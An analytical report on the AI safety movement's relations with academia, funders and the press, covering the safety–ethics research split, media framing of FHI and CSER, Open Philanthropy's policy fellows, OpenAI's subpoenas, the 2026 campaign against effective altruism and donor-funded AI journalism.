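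Torres has defended the term TESCREAL but conceded that it was meant for people whom Gebru and Torres consider "deeply problematic". A critic quoted in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* replied that this made the term an accusation by design. The history can help explain why some scholars distrust the field, but an argument about dangerous machines could be sound even if the people who first made it held ugly views. Both papers still have influence, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses them to argue that AI safety grew up mainly outside universities and neglects harm to Black people.

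### Measuring the split between safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that already occur, such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separately ethics and safety researchers work. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. One of the safety keywords was "Tool AI", the phrase Karnofsky made popular in 2012. They then mapped which researchers had written papers together.

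Roytburg and Miller reported that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, either safety or ethics. Researchers from different camps were also harder to connect through chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were random.

The divide between safety and ethics researchers is probably real, but the headline figure of 83.1 per cent exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' were with their own side. Those two figures produce exactly 83.1 per cent overall if the network contains only two groups. Yet 51 per cent of the authors in the network had published on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller seem to have left these people out or assigned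 each to one side, and either choice hides much of the contact between the two groups.

Roytburg and Miller's finding that a few people connect the two communities is weaker still. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities, but when the labels were shuffled at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of that concentration comes from a few people writing many papers, which is common in science. The study also covers only conference papers from 2020 onwards, so it cannot show whether the early organisations' funding or lack of academic ties caused the split.

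Much of what computer scientists call safety research has little to do with those organisations. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with making systems cope with noisy or unusual data. They worried that linking safety so closely with existential risk could put off researchers who care about safe systems but don't share that concern. They excluded forums such as LessWrong, where much of the AI risk organisations' work appeared, so their sample understates that work. The review still shows that a researcher could have a respectable career in AI safety without dealing with MIRI or FHI.

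Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Independent checking may be one of those strengths. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on aligning AI with human values. Nine openly discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample was a small pilot that Navaie assessed alone, and Navaie estimates that the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Even then, most readers who can't check a result themselves would have to rely on the reputation of the people who produced it.

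## How did journalists treat the funders and the university names?

Most journalists who wrote about the early organisations could not check the research themselves, so they needed another way to show readers why the organisations deserved attention. They could do this in a few words by mentioning a university post, a famous scientist or a rich donor. The same details could later count against the organisation.

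### Four moments in the coverage

Before 2012 the press often presented the Singularity Institute as one of Peter Thiel's interests. Boing Boing mentioned his backing when it covered the 2007 fundraising campaign, and Xconomy's article on the San Francisco donors' evening was mainly about Thiel's challenge to other rich people. In November 2011 the New Yorker ran *No Death, No Taxes*, George Packer's profile of Thiel, which included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a dinner guest, because Thiel funded his institute. Packer wrote that Yudkowsky was self-taught, had not gone past the eighth grade and had written a very long Harry Potter story. These details made Yudkowsky memorable but gave readers who didn't know him little reason to trust his opinion of AI.

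CSER got a different reception in November 2012. The BBC covered the announcement under the headline "Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied", and other outlets called the new body a "Terminator centre". The labels were mocking, but the BBC still treated the plan as news, even though CSER had no funding, research staff or findings at the time. The plan probably wouldn't have received national coverage without Cambridge's name and the involvement of the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of Skype.

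Three years later, a year after *Superintelligence* appeared, the New Yorker published *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's long profile of Nick Bostrom. Khatchadourian presented Bostrom as a philosopher who ran an Oxford institute and whose book had impressed people such as Bill Gates. He also described Bostrom's earlier involvement in transhumanism, but treated it as part of his intellectual history.

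When FHI closed in April 2024, the Guardian called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher" in the headline of its news report. About a week later, the paper's website carried a longer article by Andrew Anthony headed "Eugenics on steroids", a phrase from Émile Torres, the critic who had found Bostrom's 1996 email. Oxford had told Bostrom the previous summer that it did not consider him a racist, but the coverage now presented transhumanism as grounds for suspicion. 404 Media, by contrast, used "pioneered" in its headline about the closure and put "existential risk" in quotation marks.

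| Moment | Article | What lent authority | What invited doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, 2011 | Packer, New Yorker | A billionaire donor | The founder's lack of schooling |
| CSER's launch, 2012 | BBC | Cambridge, Martin Rees, the co-founder of Skype | "Robot uprising" |
| FHI after *Superintelligence*, 2015 | Khatchadourian, New Yorker | Oxford, famous admirers | Bostrom's transhumanist past |
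| FHI's closure, 2024 | Guardian news report | Oxford | "Elon Musk-backed" |
| FHI's closure, 2024 | Anthony, on the Guardian's website | Oxford | "Eugenics on steroids" |

Nobody seems to have published a systematic content analysis of how reporters described these organisations, with every mention of a donor, degree or university recorded across a defined sample of articles. A few conspicuous articles cannot show an overall trend. The nearest large study, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, 2017), covers AI in general, using 30 years of New York Times articles up to 2016. Fast and Horvitz found that the newspaper discussed AI far more after 2009 and was more often optimistic than pessimistic throughout, while worries about losing control of AI grew in the later years. These findings fit the greater interest in FHI after 2014,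 but they do not show why reporters trusted one organisation over another.

### Musk's name

Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and announced his $10m gift to FLI the following January. His support brought attention as well as money to organisations that few people had heard of. Robohub put his name and the sum in its headline. Oxford University's press office evidently thought that readers would care more about Musk than about existential risk, and it announced the grant to FHI and CSER under the title *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, which names neither institute.

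By April 2024 Musk had bought Twitter and become a far more divisive public figure. The Guardian could use his support for FHI, which Oxford had once advertised, to make the institute look suspect, or at least to connect its obscure closure with someone readers already had opinions about.

The headline was true but gave a poor idea of who had funded FHI. FHI researchers won $1.8m in FLI's first competition, and since Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of that competition's money, Musk's share was around $1.5m. Open Philanthropy had given FHI more than $20m by 2022. "Moskovitz-backed" would have described the institute's finances better, although fewer readers would have recognised the name. The damage to FHI was limited to its reputation, because it had already closed. FLI was still operating and had more to lose from its old connection with Musk, as it found in 2025.

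### Politico and the policy fellows

Reporters paid much closer attention to donors once governments began to consider regulating AI. In July 2023 Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post described how a "billionaire-backed movement" was recruiting students at Stanford and other leading universities to work on AI safety. In her article, Stanford's name showed how far the donors' money had reached rather than reassuring readers about the research.

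The best-known investigation came that October, when Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many of them had come through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a charity that Politico said Open Philanthropy had "effectively created". The foundation gave Horizon $2.9m in seed funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

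Soon after Politico's story, The Chronicle of Philanthropy explained that Horizon trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements. The hosts included Senate offices, the Department of Defense and two large think tanks, the RAND Corporation and the Brookings Institution. An office with a small budget gains a specialist whose salary someone else pays.

Bordelon raised two concerns about this. One was that the fellows belonged to a network that wanted Washington to concentrate on long-term dangers, which critics feared would push aside more immediate rules. The other was that the leading AI companies might benefit, since some had ties to the same network. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30m, and the wife of Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had helped to found Anthropic.

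The funding is well documented, unlike its effect on legislation. Most of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, two of Open Philanthropy's main concerns, so the choice of specialists could have changed what people in an office noticed even if nobody told a fellow what to think. The theory that the safety agenda serves the big companies looks weaker than it did in 2023, because OpenAI has since been in open conflict with several safety groups.

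Other outlets made the accusation stronger as they repeated it. Within days Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote in Fortune that the organisation was "covertly wielding influence". Yet Open Philanthropy published its grants in a searchable public database, even if a visitor to a senator's office might not have known who paid a particular adviser. The New American, a right-wing magazine, went further and blamed "deep-pocketed companies" for stoking fears to improve their profits. Politico had reported that a foundation was paying for staff and had said only that companies might benefit.

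Horizon's answer was that lawmakers had struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy, and that it hoped to supply people who understood the next technologies before Congress made the same mistakes. Open Philanthropy disliked the coverage, and by late 2025 it had hired experienced political communications staff and changed its name to Coefficient Giving. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) quotes a statement from its communications director, Naina Bajekal. She said that AI could speed up science and economic growth but might also bring unprecedented risks, and called this "a common-sense view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". Her statement reasonably defends the foundation's motives, but it does not address whether one foundation should pay for so many advisers on a single subject.

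The Washington Examiner returned to Horizon in 2025, when the debate had moved to restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Effective altruists tend to support the restrictions, but the paper acknowledged that national security hawks do too. Because the two groups want the same policy for different reasons, it is very difficult to credit the result to one donor's fellows.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

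In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit brought against it by Musk, one of its co-founders, to investigate its critics' donors. It subpoenaed documents from at least seven charities that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The charities complained that the demands were far too broad and amounted to intimidation.

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the small AI safety charity Encode, received two subpoenas from OpenAI in early August, one addressed to Encode and the other to him personally. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case and that OpenAI wanted to find any conflicts of interest or links to competitors. The Decoder reported that he also called it standard procedure to have a sheriff deliver the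 papers.

The Decoder quoted OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary as saying that the groups would "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". Calvin thought that OpenAI could not believe his colleagues cared about the issue.

OpenAI had some reason to ask. Musk owned a rival AI company, and if he had secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI, that would have been relevant to a lawsuit between them. But answering a subpoena takes a charity with a few employees time and money whatever its accounts reveal, and the prospect may discourage others from criticising the company. Musk's 2015 gift to FLI was also poor evidence about who was directing criticism ten years later, and by then Vitalik Buterin had given FLI cryptocurrency worth more than 60 times as much.

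### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 US officials used effective altruism as a political insult. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026) explains in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the administration feared losing ground to China and hurting a stock market that AI shares had driven up.

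The movement was an easy target. In a 2024 survey of its members, 70 per cent leaned left, three-quarters were white, and the average age was 32. Many members work at the companies building the most advanced AI. But by September 2026 worry about AI had spread far beyond the movement. A Politico poll found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini noted that opposition to AI seemed to have grown since the officials began their campaign, and that some people saw the attacks as an attempt to discredit a widely held concern by linking it to an unpopular group.

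Several publications supported the same argument with evidence about donors. Crozier (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warned of harm from AI. In October, Wang (2026) alleged in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that charities, researchers and political action committees were involved in a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a compulsory slowdown. That article appeared in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Thiel co-founded in 1987, long before he backed and then rejected the Singularity Institute's cause.

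Some of the figures in this campaign were misleading. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, said that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9bn, and the New York Post presented this as spending by "doomers". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's story deceptive. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety totalled $519m across 2024 and 2025, so most of the $5.9bn was probably for global health, farm animals and its other causes. A second figure, $611m, combined donations to candidates and political groups with grants to AI safety organisations such as FLI, which use the money quite differently.

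The Post also quoted Nathan Leamer, executive director of Build American AI, who said that people promoting AI "doomerism" had "zero regard for the consequences". Investors in AI companies, including the firm Andreessen Horowitz, finance the political network behind his own group. By the standard he applied to others, readers should have been equally suspicious of his opinion.

Safety groups reply that their support is too varied for a few donors to have manufactured it. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". All four, along with labour unions and a conservative think tank, had endorsed a declaration that called for keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. They are hard to see as Coefficient Giving's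 agents. But The Philadelphia Inquirer pointed out that these allies did not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears, and that safety groups had paid to support online videos. The donors helped to publicise public unease about AI that they had not created.

### Who pays for AI journalism?

The NBC report on OpenAI's subpoenas started a dispute over its author's funding. The author held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a charity launched in 2022 that pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms. Time, Bloomberg, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times have all taken Tarbell fellows. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that FLI, one of the groups in the report, was among Tarbell's donors, and NBC quietly added a disclosure.

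NBC should have included that disclosure from the start, because readers could reasonably want to know it. But FLI's contribution was tiny. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of grants, lists $150,000 from FLI out of almost $26m that Tarbell had received by October 2026. Coefficient Giving supplied 89 per cent and Jaan Tallinn 8 per cent. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder, were early investors in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Those investments would have been a stronger ground for complaint.

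Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that fellows and their editors had complete control over stories, and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. People at several host newsrooms confirmed that their own editors supervised the fellows. Some of the fellows' articles were favourable to AI, and others criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

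OpenAI's allies think that newsrooms are accepting free labour and tilting their coverage in return. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* supported this claim by listing what fellows had written about: cheating, models that deceive their users, alleged bigotry in AI systems and data centres' electricity use. The articles were often critical, but the list does little to support the charge that donors wanted to promote fears of extinction, since most of these are present-day problems that any technology reporter might cover.

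Tani, media editor of the news site Semafor, thought fellows had produced real scoops but that editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view. Semafor had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani asked a media ethics expert for an opinion, but the expert had ties to one of the organisations and declined.

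In October 2026, Tarbell promised to spend $10m on journalism by the end of 2027, a plan first reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). The first recipient was the American public broadcaster NPR, which received $480,000 for a video podcast, *Machine Gods*, and $250,000 for a desk covering politics, money and power. Together, the two grants were almost twice the roughly $400,000 that Tarbell had given to reporting projects in the previous four years, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

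Crosson describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell names every donor of more than $10,000 and asks its partners to disclose its support. These rules can protect a story from interference, but Tarbell still decides which kinds of story get extra money. Its priorities include the leading AI companies and their influence on American politics. So even if no donor reads a draft, a newspaper that would otherwise have hired a health reporter might hire somebody to investigate OpenAI.

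Another dispute followed in November 2026, over Jasmine Sun, whom the New York Times had just hired to write about AI. The website ZeroHedge made the allegations, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026) relayed them to Chinese readers. Earlier that year, Sun had received $50,000 from a residency for reporters at Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. Omidyar Network had bought $1.5m of Anthropic shares in 2024, and they were worth more than $55m when the company went public. On the day Anthropic set its share price, the Times ran Sun's essay about what the company's employees believed and did not mention the grant.

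Omidyar Network replied that its resident reporters had full editorial independence. Crosson said that Tarbell, which had also supported Sun, had funded a different article, about data centres, and that the article had disclosed the funding. ZeroHedge did not include a response from the Times, and there is no direct evidence that any investor influenced the essay. The case for disclosure is still strong, because the residency was recent, the donor stood to gain from the share sale, and one sentence would have let readers judge for themselves.

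AI companies also fund journalism on a similar scale. Tofel (2026) reports in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25m in cash in the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google. It also offers more than 50 local news organisations its business version of ChatGPT and credits for using its models, which may turn them into customers.

OpenAI went further in 2026 and bought TBPN, an online technology talk show with about 70,000 viewers per episode. The Nation (2026) cited a Financial Times report that put the price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, so OpenAI paid several times more for one friendly programme than it had given newsrooms in cash. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, said she wanted "a real, constructive conversation about the changes AI creates". The Decoder suggested that the purchase could be seen as "lobbying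 dressed up as journalism". Viewers can easily find out who owns TBPN, whereas readers of a Tarbell fellow's article depend on the newspaper to mention the connection.

The Pulitzer Center gives journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate AI. The Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of pushing "extinction narratives". The Center's nine fellows for 2026–27 will report on data centres, surveillance and governments' use of AI. The Center is also a funder choosing which subjects to support, and a reporter who took extinction seriously might struggle to win one of its grants.

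Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, opposes vetting donors for their politics. He argues that if a newsroom bans some donors, readers may doubt that it can cover them fairly, and it seems to endorse the donors it accepts. He applies this to OpenAI's money despite his misgivings about the company, and by the same reasoning, editors could accept Tarbell's. Tofel discloses that two of the organisations that pass on OpenAI's grants occasionally employ him as a consultant.
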